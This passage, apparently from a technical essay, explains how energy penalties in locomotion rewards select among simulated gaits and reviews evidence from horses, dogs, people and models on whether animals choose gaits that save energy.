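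Fatigue and energy use can also diverge in living people. In *Humans trade off whole-body energy cost to avoid overburdening muscles while walking*, McDonald, Cusumano and colleagues (2022) had ten people walk in a crouch on the level and upright on slopes of up to 24 percent. They compared the crouch with the steepest slope that each person preferred to crouching. The crouch used less metabolic power, 7.84 watts per kilogram of body mass compared with 9.46 on the slope. But the average squared activation in seven leg muscles, available for eight people, was 84 percent higher in the crouch, largely because crouching overloaded the muscles that straighten the knee. Penalizing squared activation instead of metabolic power would therefore change the favored gait from the crouch to upright walking on the slope.

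Metabolic energy is what the body spends in total, and researchers usually measure it from oxygen intake and carbon dioxide output. Simulated muscles do not breathe, so a simulation needs a formula. Koelewijn, Heinrich and van den Bogert (2019), in *Metabolic cost calculations of gait using musculoskeletal energy models, a comparison study*, compared seven of them. Four have the form

metabolic power = mechanical power + heat of activation + heat of maintaining force + heat of shortening or lengthening

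Margaria's formula, the simplest, has no separate heat terms. It assumes that a muscle is 25 percent efficient when it shortens and 120 percent efficient when it lengthens. A muscle therefore uses 4 joules to do 1 joule of work while shortening, and about 0.83 joules to absorb 1 joule while lengthening.

Koelewijn and her colleagues tested the seven formulas on twelve people walking at two speeds, uphill, downhill and on the level. All the formulas closely followed the measured changes between conditions, with correlations of at least 0.90. They agreed much less on the amount of energy used, with averages for level walking ranging from 1.1 to 4.3 joules per kilogram per metre. The formulas also share some of the gaps in mechanical power. Margaria's gives zero for a muscle that holds a load without moving, so holding a crouch counts as using no energy. Four of the others gave negative energy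 use for a calf muscle that lengthened under load, so braking again reduces the total.

A formula can estimate energy use fairly accurately and still work badly as a penalty. Afschrift, Kistemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the predictive capability of human gait simulations*, found that the formula in their walking model let muscles turn up to 58 percent of their energy into work on average, compared with 20 to 30 percent in laboratory experiments. They replaced it with Margaria's formula and ran the optimization again. The model then accurately predicted how metabolic power rises with speed, but its stride frequency and joint torques no longer matched those of people. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the new formula, because earlier researchers had hand-tuned the other weights in the objective function with a heat-based formula in place. But optimizing against a formula,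 unlike measuring an existing gait with it, also favors movements whose energy use the formula underestimates.

In *Rapid predictive simulations with complex musculoskeletal models*, the simulation matched human walking best when the metabolic rate was squared. Without the squaring, the simulated person's trunk swayed too much. Squaring penalizes short bursts of effort more heavily. Using 100 watts for one second and none for the next takes as much energy as using 50 watts for two seconds, but the sum of squares is twice as large.

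### Energy per metre

All of these measures except squared torque and activation are rates of energy use. Dividing average power P by speed v gives the energy used per metre, P/v, which is the cost of transport without the usual division by body weight.

Dividing power by speed changes which behavior scores best. Standing still does well under a penalty on power because it uses very little, but its energy per metre is infinite because it covers no distance. Very slow walking also has a high energy per metre if P includes the power the body needs to stay upright or alive, because a slow walker uses that power for longer on every metre. Researchers often subtract the power of quiet standing, so figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies treat it the same way.

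If two gaits have the same speed, the one with lower power also uses less energy per metre, so dividing power by speed doesn't change their ranking.

### How the weight selects a gait

With a penalty, the agent maximizes

R − λC

where R is the progress reward and C the energy cost, both averaged over time. An invented example shows how the choice depends on λ. Suppose that a body has three options, that it falls equally rarely with each, and that C is absolute power in watts.

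| Behavior | Progress reward | Power | Net at λ = 0 | Net at λ = 0.0001 | Net at λ = 0.001 | Net at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flailing | 1.00 | 300 W | **1.00** | **0.970** | 0.70 | −2.00 |
| Normal walk | 0.98 | 120 W | 0.98 | 0.968 | **0.86** | −0.22 |
| Standing still | 0.40 | 20 W | 0.40 | 0.398 | 0.38 | **0.20** |

The walk beats flailing when

0.98 − 120λ > 1.00 − 300λ

which simplifies to 180λ > 0.02, so λ must exceed about 0.00011 per watt. It beats standing still when

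0.98 − 120λ > 0.40 − 20λ

which simplifies to 0.58 > 100λ, so λ must be below 0.0058. Between those bounds the walk is the best of the three. The upper bound is about 52 times the lower one, which seems to leave plenty of room for error.

The range of λ that favors the walk shrinks quickly if there is another low-power gait. Suppose the body can also shuffle along at 60 watts for a reward of 0.97. The walk earns 0.01 more than the shuffle but uses 60 watts more, so it scores higher only if λ is below 0.01/60, or about 0.00017. The useful range is now 0.00011 to 0.00017. If the shuffle earned 0.975, the upper bound would drop to about 0.00008, which is below the lower bound, so no weight would make the walk score highest. Flailing would score highest with a small weight, and the shuffle would with a larger one.

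The same algebra works for any pair of behaviors. The lead of the wanted one over the unwanted one is

(R_wanted − R_unwanted) − λ(C_wanted − C_unwanted)

If the unwanted behavior takes more effort than the wanted one, the second bracket is negative, and the wanted behavior's lead grows as λ rises. The bracket is positive when the unwanted behavior takes less effort, so raising λ shrinks the lead. If the unwanted behavior also earns at least as much progress reward, the wanted behavior loses at every positive λ and can win only under a different reward or a different measure of effort.

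The choice of measure can change which behavior is penalized more. Suppose the flailing body's 300 watts of absolute power consist of 165 watts of pushing and 135 of braking, and the walker's 120 watts consist of 75 of pushing and 45 of braking. Signed power, which subtracts braking from pushing, is 30 watts for both. The penalty is therefore the same for both at any λ, and flailing keeps its lead of 0.02.

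Weights do not carry over directly from one project to another. If a designer doubles every other term in the reward, the same λ has half its former effect, and a heavier robot usually needs more power for the same gait. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small humanoid robot with fixed weights spanning a hundredfold range. The low weights did not reduce its energy use, and the high ones made it fall often.

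### Open-ended speed and target speed

So far each behavior has had a fixed speed. If the reward keeps growing with speed, the penalty also determines how fast the agent goes. Suppose that the agent earns 1 point for each metre per second, and that moving at speed v takes this much more power than standing still:

P(v) = 20 + 50v²

The numbers are invented, but it is realistic that each further increase in speed takes more effort than the last. The net reward, v − λ(20 + 50v²), peaks where its slope, 1 − 100λv, is zero, so the best speed is v = 0.01/λ.

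| λ (per watt) | Best speed | Extra power | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 4 m/s | 820 W | 1.95 |
| 0.005 | 2 m/s | 220 W | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 1 m/s | 70 W | 0.30 |
| 0.0158 | 0.63 m/s | 40 W | 0 |

Doubling the weight λ halves the speed, until the agent stops. Moving is worthwhile only if v is greater than λP(v), which means the energy per metre, P(v)/v, must be less than 1/λ. Here the energy per metre is 20/v + 50v, which has a minimum of about 63 joules at 0.63 metres per second. Once λ exceeds 1/63, or about 0.0158, the penalty is greater than the reward at every speed. So as λ rises, the agent slows to the speed at which it uses the least energy per metre, then stands still. The same holds for any power curve that bends upward in this way.

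Adding an energy penalty to an open-ended speed reward changes both how efficiently the body moves and how fast it goes. The new gait may look more natural because it wastes less effort at a given speed, or simply because the body is moving more slowly, so researchers have to compare gaits at matched speeds to separate the two effects. The penalty also prevents an agent from reaching its top speed if the last bit of speed takes a lot of effort. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking*, dropped the effort penalty when they wanted their simulated humans to run as fast as possible.

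A target speed removes most of this effect. Fu and colleagues subtracted 20 points for each metre per second by which the A1 missed its target, and 0.04 points for each watt used. Slowing down could raise the reward only if it saved more than 500 watts (20/0.04) for each metre per second lost. Their policies used 41.2 units of energy per metre when trotting at 0.97 metres per second and 90.7 when bouncing at 1.44. If the units are joules, that is about 40 and 131 watts, a difference of roughly 190 watts per metre per second. Missing the target was therefore unlikely to raise the reward, so the penalty could act almost entirely on how the robot moved.

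The same numbers give a rough upper bound for the weight λ. The A1 also earned a survival bonus of 20 times the target speed, which exactly offset what it lost by standing still, so a motionless robot earned about zero. A robot trotting at its target of 0.9 metres per second earned a bonus of 18 points and used about 40 watts, so standing still would have paid better only if λ had exceeded about 0.45, roughly eleven times the actual weight. Even so, the robot first learned to stand still and began to move only later in training.

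The shape of the speed reward affects how closely the agent keeps to its target speed. For walking, Schumacher and colleagues used a reward of exp[−(v − 1.2)²] below a target of 1.2 metres per second and a constant 1 above it. The curve is nearly flat just below the target, where a walker that is 0.1 metres per second too slow loses only 1 percent of the speed reward, so even a small effort penalty can make it settle slightly below 1.2. A walker that stands still earns 24 percent of the full speed reward. Exceeding the target earns nothing extra, and the researchers observed that the effort penalty alone kept the walkers from speeding up.

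Some methods fix the speed and let the optimizer find the movement that takes the least effort. In *The Energetic Benefit of Robotic Gait Selection*, Smit-Anseeuw, Gleason and colleagues (2017) did this for a model of the two-legged robot RAMone, minimizing electrical energy per metre at each speed. Walking used the least energy at low speeds, and running with a long airborne phase used the least at higher speeds.

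## Evidence that animals choose economical gaits

When Smit-Anseeuw and colleagues used an optimizer to minimize energy, the gait it found changed from walking to running as speed rose. Horses and people make a similar switch. If they do it to save energy, then an energy penalty gives a simulated body an incentive that shapes natural movement and that a progress reward leaves out. Otherwise, the similarity between their gaits and those of energy-penalized robots may be partly a coincidence.

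### Horses on a treadmill

The best-known evidence comes from three small horses. In *Gait and the energetics of locomotion in horses*, Hoyt and Taylor (1981) had them walk, trot and gallop on a motorized treadmill and measured their oxygen consumption at each speed. Horses normally change gait as they speed up, so at most speeds only one gait can be measured. To compare two gaits at the same speed, Hoyt and Taylor trained the horses to extend their gaits, for example to keep trotting at speeds where they would usually gallop.

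The horses' energy use per metre followed a U-shaped curve in each gait. Taylor, one of the two researchers, recalled in *Force development during sustained locomotion* (1985) that the energy needed to cover a given distance rose significantly at speeds above or below the most economical one. When the horses moved over open ground, they chose the most economical speeds within each gait. The minimum energy per metre was about the same for the walk, the trot and the gallop. *Physiological response to a breed evaluation field test in Icelandic horses* cites Hoyt and Taylor's work as showing that extending a gait could increase oxygen use by up to 70 percent. Fu and colleagues later plotted curves for their A1 robot that resemble the horses'.

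These results directly show that the speeds animals prefer within a gait match the economical ones. The evidence on when they change gait is less clear. If horses change gait to save energy, they should do so at the speed where the energy curves for the two gaits cross. The 1981 experiment roughly supports this, but Hoyt and Taylor did not determine the speeds of the changes rigorously. Taylor later proposed that animals switch from a trot to a gallop to reduce the peak stress on their muscles, and Granatosky, Bryce and colleagues (2018), in *Inter-stride variability triggers gait transitions in mammals and birds*, point to variation between strides as the trigger.

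Even the match between preferred and economical speeds has more than one explanation. A horse might choose a speed because it uses less energy, or it might often move at that speed for other reasons, and its muscles and tendons have adapted to make it economical. Practice could also inflate the difference in energy use between gaits, since a horse has far less experience of a very fast trot than of a gallop.

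One way to separate these explanations is to change which speed uses the least energy per metre and see whether the animal changes speed to match. Wickler, Hoyt and colleagues (2000) did this in *Preferred speed and cost of transport* by having six horses trot on the level and up a slope. According to a summary by the horse-nutrition company Mad Barn, the most economical trotting speed was lower on the slope, and the horses' preferred speed fell by a similar amount. Long-standing habit alone would not predict that. But a slope also changes how the horse divides its weight between its front and hind legs and how hard its muscles have to push, so the horses may have been responding to something other than energy use.

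### Walking and running from a point on two legs

An experimenter can only measure gaits that an animal is willing to perform. A mathematical model can also evaluate gaits that no animal has tried. Srinivasan and Ruina (2006), in *Computer optimization of a minimal biped model discovers walking and running*, reduced a person to a single point of mass on two weightless legs that can lengthen and shorten. The legs have no springs, and at most one foot touches the ground at a time. Since the force in the leg can rise and fall in any pattern during a step, the model can move in infinitely many ways. A computer searched among them for the gait with the lowest value of

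C = W / (m g d)

where W is the work the leg does in pushing during one step, m is the body's mass, g is the acceleration of gravity and d is the length of the step.

Without further limits, the search could bring C almost to zero in ways useless to a person. Very long legs let the body roll like a giant wheel with many spokes. Tiny steps take almost no energy, because the model's weightless legs take none to swing. If the average speed can be close to zero, the body can stay balanced on one leg in the middle of a step almost forever. Srinivasan and Ruina therefore fixed the leg length and ran the search separately for many combinations of speed and step length.

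At low speeds the search settled on a walk in which the body swings over a straight leg like an upside-down pendulum. At high speeds it settled on a run with very short bounces between flights. In both gaits the leg does no work for most of the step, because its length does not change during the swing and it exerts no force during a flight. The leg works only when the body's path has to bend upward from the end of one arc into the start of the next.

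For short steps, Srinivasan and Ruina's formulas for the two gaits reduce to approximately

- Walking: C = D V² / 8
- Running: C = D / (8 V²)

where D is the step length divided by the leg length, and V is the square root of the Froude number. In walking, the step length determines how sharply the path bends, so a faster walker has to redirect a faster-moving body through the same angle. In running, a higher speed shortens each flight. The body has less time to fall and lands at a shallower angle. At V = 0.5, running takes 16 times as much work as walking, and at V = 1 the two are equal.

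Longer steps move the crossover to a lower speed. People usually start to run at a V of about 0.65, which is about 7 kilometres per hour for a person with legs 0.9 metres long, and take steps about 0.95 times their leg length. In the model, walking stops being the gait that uses the least energy close to this speed and step length. The model has no parameters that could have been adjusted to produce this match.

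The model also gives a reason why people bob up and down when they walk. Keeping the body at a constant height was never the gait that used the least energy in the model. Experiments on people have also found that walking this way takes more energy than normal walking.

Between walking and running, the search found a third gait, the pendular run, which combines the swing over a straight leg with a short flight. People seem to use it little, which is evidence against the model as an account of human movement. However, Usherwood (2010), in *Inverted pendular running*, found that birds use it at speeds between their walk and their run, four years after the model had predicted the gait.

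The calculation assumes that people minimize muscle work, so it cannot prove that they do. It shows that this assumption and very simple mechanics are enough to produce the two gaits people use. It leaves out a great deal, including tendons, the effort of swinging the legs and the energy muscles use to hold a load still. Including leg swing would not change how the gaits rank if its energy depended only on speed and step length, because every gait's total would rise equally. Including tendons would not change the order either if they returned the same share of the work in every gait, because all the totals would shrink in proportion. More complicated effects could change the ranking.

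### Thousands of ways to use four legs

A four-legged animal can put down and lift its feet in 5,040 different orders, but by the mid-1970s researchers had recorded only 21 kinds of sequence. Polet and Bertram (2019), in *An inelastic quadrupedal model discovers four-beat walking*, asked whether saving energy could explain why animals use so few. They extended the two-legged model to a rigid trunk with four weightless legs, one point mass at the hips and another at the shoulders. Because the model moves in a vertical plane, some sequences that differ only in left and right are equivalent, but 2,352 distinct sequences remain. The model could also leave a leg unused.

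Polet and Bertram's measure of effort had two parts. The first was the work done by the legs, in braking as well as pushing. The second was a penalty proportional to the square of the rate at which the force in each leg changed. Experiments on people suggest that muscles use extra energy when their force changes quickly, although physiologists do not know why. Minimizing work alone also tends to produce infinitely short, infinitely strong pushes, which the penalty prevents. Polet and Bertram chose the penalty's weighting to match measurements of one walking Dalmatian, then kept it for the other dogs. The penalty made up about a quarter of the total effort for the Dalmatian.

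The most economical solutions from more than 8,000 random starting guesses were always a walk with four evenly spaced footfalls or a run with two beats per stride, apart from slight deviations at higher speeds. With the proportions of a Belgian Malinois, a kind of shepherd dog, the model changed from walking to running at about 1.4 to 1.5 metres per second, compared with about 1.7 in real dogs of that breed. The four-beat walk was the most economical gait for the Dalmatian whatever the weight on the second penalty.

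Polet and Bertram gave their model the stride lengths that real dogs use at each speed, so it only had to find the best way to move within a stride of that length. Because the model moves in a plane, a trot and a pace are identical in it. It can explain why dogs run with two beats, but not why they usually pair diagonal legs instead of legs on the same side.

Galloping was never the model's most economical gait, even well above the speed at which dogs start to gallop. But the difference was small; at one high speed, a gallop took only 3 percent more energy than the most economical trot. The model's stiff back may explain why galloping took more energy, since other models favor galloping at high speeds when the spine can bend and spring back. Polet and Bertram also found that many different footfall patterns took similar amounts of energy at high speeds. When the savings are that small, other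 factors could easily determine which gait an animal uses.

### Why trot at all?

The two-beat run is harder to explain than it looks. Icelandic horses have a running gait called the tölt, in which the four feet land one at a time at even intervals. The body therefore has four short falls per stride instead of the trot's two longer ones. A shorter fall ends at a lower speed, and the energy of a fall grows with the square of that speed, so four short falls take less work to reverse than two long ones. Usherwood (2019), in *An extension to the collisional model of the energetic cost of support*, calculated the work needed per stride for the up-and-down motion:

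- Trot: m g² T² / 16
- Tölt: m g² T² / 32

where T is the duration of a stride. On this count the tölt needs only half the work, and no animal should trot.

The calculation so far treats the body as a single point. In a real tölt, each hind foot pushes on the back of the body and tips the nose down, and each forefoot tips it up again. A trotting animal pushes with a hind foot and a forefoot together, and the two effects cancel. Usherwood calculated that rocking the body back and forth adds this much work to the tölt:

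(m g² T² / 32) × (m L² / 4I)

Here L is the distance from hip to shoulder, and I is the pitch moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to tip the body nose-up or nose-down. Adding the two parts of the tölt and comparing the total with the trot gives a simple condition. Trotting takes less work if

4I / (m L²) < 1

The ratio would be 1 if half the animal's mass sat at its hips and half at its shoulders. It falls below 1 when more of the mass is near the middle, because such a body tips more easily and wastes more energy in rocking. Polet and Bertram cite an estimate of 0.84 for dogs. At that value, a tölt would take about 10 percent more work than a trot.

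The condition could also explain why some animals, such as elephants and giraffes, do not trot at intermediate speeds. If so, the ratio should be below 1 in animals that trot and above 1 in those that never do. Usherwood tried to test this but could not settle it, because the ratio is sensitive to small errors in measuring the back, and a running animal's back changes length during a stride. The theory also assumes that tendons waste the same share of energy in every gait.

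In a second calculation, Usherwood let the legs push at an angle so that the body would not tip in any gait. The calculation correctly predicted that animals switch from a trot to a canter, a three-beat gait related to the gallop, as they speed up. But it also predicted that they would return to trotting at still higher speeds, which they do not do.

### A simulated horse with muscles

All these models replace muscles with a formula for work. In *Muscle-Driven Predictive Physics Simulations of Quadrupedal Locomotion in the Horse*, van Bijlert, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2024) built a 545-kilogram horse with 50 muscles and let an optimizer choose when each muscle should contract. In most runs, the optimizer mainly minimized estimated metabolic energy per metre. Only one run used recordings of real horses' movements, which it was set up to track. To see how the gait would change with speed,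 the researchers raised the target speed in steps of half a metre per second and started each search from the previous solution.

The simulated horse changed from walking to running at about 2.25 metres per second, within the range of 2.08 to 2.55 at which real horses of that size should change. It then either paced or used a form of tölt. Most horses trot at these speeds, but a pace and a trot are equivalent in this model because it moves in a plane. The tölt is a real mismatch, since ordinary warmblood horses do not use it. It also took far more energy than pacing in the simulation, nearly six times as much at 3.25 metres per second. The optimizer produced it because it was stuck in a local optimum, as it was with the simulated runners that learned to move on their backs.

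A second mismatch is that the simulated strides were 34 to 42 percent shorter than those of real horses at speeds between 2.75 and 5.75 metres per second. When van Bijlert and colleagues forced the model to take strides of realistic length, its energy use at running speeds rose substantially. So either real horses do not choose their stride to minimize metabolic energy, or the model underestimates the energy that short, quick strides require. The researchers suspect the model is at fault because it lacks many of the springy tendons and ligaments in a horse's lower legs, and its muscles have no mass of their own, which may make rapid movements require too little energy for such a large animal. Their suspicion is reasonable, but until a better model produces longer strides, the simulation does not support the idea that horses choose their stride length to save energy.

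The model also did not switch to a gallop as the target speed increased. It galloped only when the researchers started it from a gallop they had found in a simpler version. Even then, with the standard muscle settings, galloping used more energy than pacing at nearly all speeds. As in Polet and Bertram's model, the back could not bend.

A simulated rat gave results closer to Hoyt and Taylor's. *Gait Generation and Its Energy Efficiency Based on Rat Neuromusculoskeletal Model* measured mechanical work per metre and found that it followed a U-shaped curve against speed in both walking and trotting. Walking took less work at slow speeds, and trotting took less at fast ones. Work per stride changed only slightly with speed, while stride length rose to a peak and then fell, so each gait took the least work per metre at almost the same speed that gave the longest stride.

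### Animal footfalls without an energy cost

An animal does not necessarily minimize energy just because a model that does so produces the same footfalls. *Minimalist analogue robot discovers animal-like walking gaits* (Smith and Usherwood, 2020) describes a four-legged robot, about nine centimetres long, that walks with animal-like gaits but has no software or central controller. Each leg has one motor and a switch that detects whether the leg is carrying weight. A loaded leg swings backward, pushing the robot along, and an unloaded leg swings forward. No electrical signals coordinate the legs, which affect one another only because each movement tips the body and shifts its weight.

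In 83 percent of cases, the robot's next foot to move was the one that comes next in the ordinary walk of most four-legged animals. Random choice among the other three feet would have given about 33 percent. The timing was much less regular than the order. Smith and Usherwood analyzed the best 25 recordings, so the robot probably walked less well on average.

Nothing in the robot measures or minimizes energy, but its gait is not necessarily wasteful. It moves each foot when that foot is carrying the least weight, a rule taken from an explanation of how grazing animals walk. According to Smith and Usherwood, such a gait is a local minimum of work, though not the global one. An animal's shape could therefore lead it to a fairly economical gait without its nervous system comparing the energy use of different gaits. If an animal's feet land in the order that energy minimization predicts, that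 is weak evidence of such a comparison. It is better evidence if the animal also switches from walking to running at the predicted speed, because far fewer explanations predict that speed.

### Moving the cheapest step rate

The most direct way to test whether walkers respond to energy use is to change how much energy walking takes. Polet and Bertram note that this is easier with people, who seem "remarkably sensitive" to the energy they spend per metre, than with animals, which are hard to train for unusual tasks.

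In *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) had people walk on a treadmill in robotic exoskeletons that resisted the movement of their knees. The resistance depended on their step rate. In one setting, quick steps met more resistance, so the step rate that used the least energy was lower than the one people normally prefer. In another, slow steps met more resistance, so the most economical rate was higher than normal. The treadmill's speed stayed constant, so a walker who took fewer steps per minute had to take longer ones.

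In both settings, people moved toward the new lowest-energy rate within minutes, although doing so saved them less than 5 percent of their energy. When the researchers briefly pulled them away from the new rate, they returned to it within seconds, too fast to have searched for it again. A general tendency to take longer or shorter steps when wearing a heavy device cannot explain the result, because the lowest-energy rate could be either above or below the usual one. Evolution and childhood practice also cannot have prepared anyone for this particular device.

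The researchers did have to prompt the walkers to try a wide range of step rates, partly by having them walk in time with a metronome. In *How humans initiate energy optimization and converge on their optimal gaits*, Selinger, Wong and colleagues (2019) found that a few people, whose steps naturally varied more, began to adapt on their own. Most kept to their old step rate, even though it no longer used the least energy, until the researchers guided them to one that used less. They then approached the best rate over tens of seconds. The researchers reproduced this pattern with a reinforcement learning model. Like a policy in training, a walker has to try a different step rate to find out that it uses less energy.

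In *Increasing the gradient of energetic cost does not initiate adaptation in human walking*, Simha, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested whether walkers failed to adapt because the energy savings were too small to notice. They pulled walkers forward or backward at the waist with a force that depended on step rate, which made energy use change more steeply with step rate than before. In the steepest setting, ordinary variation in a person's steps could change energy use by about 10 percent. The walkers still did not adapt spontaneously, but they did adapt after a metronome led them to a step rate that used less energy, and they saved about 5 percent.

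This repeats the main finding with a different device and also limits it. People will move to a step rate that uses less energy once they have experienced it, but they do not reliably search for one. Selinger and two of her co-authors worked on all three studies, so the later two are not independent replications.

The experiments show that energy use, or something that changes with it, affects how people walk, but they do not identify what the nervous system senses. Resistance at the knee raises muscle activation as well as metabolic energy use, and a walker who avoided hard muscular effort would often make the same choice as one who saved energy. McDonald and colleagues could distinguish the two explanations only by comparing crouched walking with walking on steep slopes, where they predicted opposite choices. All three studies concerned step rate within a walk, so they do not show what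 makes a person start running.

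## Where animals depart from the energy minimum

The step-rate experiments changed how people walked but didn't make them choose between walking and running. If animals minimize energy, they should switch from a walk to a run at the speed where the energy curves of the two gaits cross. The measured crossing speed often differs from the speed at which animals actually switch, and researchers disagree about why.

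### Peak force

Ten years after his treadmill study with Hoyt, Taylor co-wrote a paper that directly challenged its conclusion. Farley and Taylor (1991), in *A mechanical trigger for the trot-gallop transition in horses*, reported that horses switched from a trot to a gallop at a speed where galloping used more energy than trotting. But the switch reduced the peak forces on muscles, tendons and bones, and presumably the risk of injury. Horses carrying weights switched at a lower speed but at the same level of force. Farley and Taylor concluded that a horse starts to gallop when the forces in its legs reach a critical level.

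Wickler, Hoyt and colleagues (2003) repeated the comparison with larger horses in *The energetics of the trot–gallop transition*. They put seven horses on a treadmill, on the level and up a 10 percent slope, and held each speed for a minute. Each horse switched back and forth between trotting and galloping over a range of speeds, rather than changing gait at a single speed. The researchers then taught the horses to trot and gallop outside their usual speeds for each gait and measured their oxygen use.

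| Average speed (m/s) | Fastest steady trot | Energy curves cross | Slowest steady gallop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 5.09 | 5.11 | 5.71 |
| 10 percent slope | 4.44 | 4.43 | 4.98 |

The crossing speeds come from only five horses on the level and four on the slope, but they closely match the speed of the fastest steady trot in both conditions. At the slowest steady gallop, which the 1991 study had used to define the switch, galloping used less energy than trotting, the opposite of the 1991 result. Wickler and colleagues called the conflict puzzling. Their horses averaged 467 kilograms, while the earlier study used ponies of about 140. The two studies also changed the treadmill's speed on different schedules, but Wickler and colleagues doubted that this could explain such different results.

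The slope was also meant to test the force explanation. A horse weighs the same uphill, and the horses trotted with the same stride rate and ground contact time as on the level, so peak forces should not have risen much. Yet they began to gallop at a lower speed. The force explanation could still be right if the slope shifts load from the forelegs to the hind legs, so that force on the forelegs limits trotting speed on the level and force on the hind legs limits it uphill. There is some evidence for such a shift, but the explanation is harder to test if the limiting legs can be chosen to fit each result.

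In the conference abstract *Do Forces Trigger The Trot-Gallop Transition?*, Smith, Olsen and colleagues, including Hoyt and Wickler, measured the forces directly by leading four horses over a force plate. At 5 metres per second, the leading foreleg hit the ground with 11 percent less force in a gallop than in a trot, but both hind legs pushed with about 10 percent more. Overall, the peak force rose by 4 percent. This is weak evidence because the study used only four horses and a lenient threshold for statistical significance. Force on the ground is also only a rough guide to force inside a tendon.

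Neither explanation accounts for the horses that changed back and forth. According to Wickler and colleagues, galloping in that range produces lower forces and uses less energy than trotting, so neither factor gives a galloping horse a reason to return to a trot. They also doubted that a horse could detect a tiny difference in metabolic rate within a couple of strides. Energy use could still have shaped the habit over years of practice or many generations, while some quicker signal triggers each switch.

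### Regular strides

Granatosky and colleagues proposed that irregular strides are the quicker signal. For each speed, they divided the standard deviation of stride duration by its mean, so strides that average 0.5 seconds and typically vary by 0.05 seconds score 10 percent. They measured opossums, capuchin monkeys and dogs on a treadmill and used published data for six more species: a bettong (a small relative of the kangaroo), a water rat, a mink, a river otter, a ptarmigan and an ostrich. They looked only at the change from a walk to the next faster gait.

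In three of the nine species, the energy curves crossed within the range of speeds at which the animals switched gait. Five others kept walking at speeds where the faster gait would probably have used less energy. Dogs, for example, switched at an average of 1.37 metres per second, although their curves came closest together at 1.11. The ninth, the ptarmigan, switched too early. Stride irregularity was a much better predictor. In every species except the water rat, it peaked near the switching speed and fell once the animal had changed gait. The water rat was one of only two species that met both of the energy account's predictions, that animals switch at the crossing speed and use less energy afterwards.

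These results are evidence against energy as the immediate trigger, but weaker evidence than the tally suggests. The dogs' energy curves often did not cross, so the researchers used the speed at which the curves were closest. When two gaits use nearly the same energy over a wide range of speeds, an animal wastes little energy by switching late. For the six published species, the researchers produced many data sets by leaving out one data point at a time, or by generating random values around a published average. Significance tests on these data sets make the results look more certain than the few original measurements can support.

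Irregular strides may also be part of the switch between gaits rather than its cause, since an animal that is about to change gait may waver. Granatosky and colleagues also accept that irregular strides probably take extra energy, because the animal has to correct them and fewer of its strides have the length that uses the least energy. If so, an animal that avoids irregular strides is saving energy indirectly.

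### Walking and running to an appointment

Granatosky and colleagues cite some studies in which people on a treadmill switch between walking and running at the speed where both gaits use the same energy, and others in which they switch earlier or later. In Hreljac's 1993 experiment, running at the speed where people normally switched felt 26 percent less strenuous than walking but used about 16 percent more energy. If people choose a gait by how strenuous it feels, they are relying on a poor measure of energy use at that speed.

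People and some animals also switch gaits at different speeds depending on whether the treadmill is speeding up or slowing down. The review *Adaptive Control Strategies for Interlimb Coordination in Legged Robots* considers this hard to explain with a metabolic trigger. If the energy curves of two gaits cross only once, they predict the same switching speed in both cases.

Supporters of the energy account reply that a treadmill sets an unnatural task because it fixes the speed at every moment. Baker, Long and Srinivasan (2025) fixed only the average speed in *Overground gait transitions are not sharp but involve gradually changing walk–run mixtures*. They gave 14 people a countdown stopwatch and asked them to cover 800 or 2,400 metres of an outdoor track, arriving exactly when the time ran out. The required average speeds ranged from 1.92 to 2.98 metres per second. At the two middle speeds,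 people mixed walking and running in 90 percent of trials. The share of running grew gradually with the required speed and reached half at about 2.5 metres per second. Most people who mixed gaits walked slowly, ran faster, and avoided the speeds in between.

Mixing walking and running can take less energy than holding one steady speed. Suppose, as an invented example, that walking at 1.5 metres per second takes 300 watts, running at 3 takes 840, and holding a steady 2.25 takes at least 640 in either gait. Someone who walks for half the time and runs for the other half also averages 2.25 metres per second, but uses an average of only 570 watts. This saves energy because the power curve has a hump where the walking and running curves meet, and a straight line between a slow walk and a faster run passes beneath it. Mixing the two speeds is impossible on a treadmill set to 2.25 metres per second,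 because the person has to match the belt's speed in either gait.

Baker and colleagues built a model that minimizes energy over the whole trip, including the energy needed to change speed and gait. It reproduced the mix of walking and running, the rising share of running, and a running speed that increases with the required average speed while walking speed stays nearly constant. It also predicted one gait change per trip. The observed median was one at three of the four speeds and two at the other.

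The agreement is only qualitative, and the model does not constrain behavior very tightly. A wide range of speeds and walking times came within 1 or 2 percent of the minimum energy. The researchers estimate that a change of gait takes about 14 joules per kilogram, compared with about 2,300 for walking 800 metres, so several extra changes would have added little to the total. People may have avoided them because changing gait is a nuisance. Still, a threshold of force or irregularity does not easily explain this experiment on its own, because a person who could hold a comfortable walk would have no reason to start running. The choice of gait must also depend on the distance and time remaining.

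The treadmill results remain a problem for the energy account. One defence is that people have too little practice near the switching speed to find the best choice. This fits the walkers in Selinger and colleagues' exoskeletons who kept an uneconomical step rate until someone led them away from it. But the defence could be used to excuse any mismatch unless it is tested separately, for example by giving people long practice in both gaits near the crossing speed.

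### A value on time

People who are late will use extra energy to arrive sooner. To account for this, some researchers assume that people minimize a weighted sum of energy and travel time. Baker and colleagues mention two examples. Carlisle and Kuo's *Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking* (2023) applies this assumption to walking speed, and Summerside, Kram and Ahmed (2018) used it to explain how people's stated preference for walking or running depends on the distance.

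In its simplest form, the total charge for each metre is

(P(v) + k) / v

where P(v) is the power needed at speed v and k is the energy a person would spend to save one second. Take the invented power curve from the discussion of penalty weights, 20 + 50v². The best speed is then √((20 + k)/50). With k at zero, this is 0.63 metres per second, the speed that uses the least energy per metre. If each second is worth 30 joules, the best speed rises to 1 metre per second.

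The value a walker places on time adds to the 20 watts that the body uses however slowly it moves. The preferred speed alone therefore cannot show whether the walker is impatient or has a higher fixed power. Separating the two requires an independent measurement of power, or a task in which the two explanations predict different choices. In the track experiment, the trip's duration was fixed, so any value on time added the same amount to every option and could not affect the choice.

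### Rough ground

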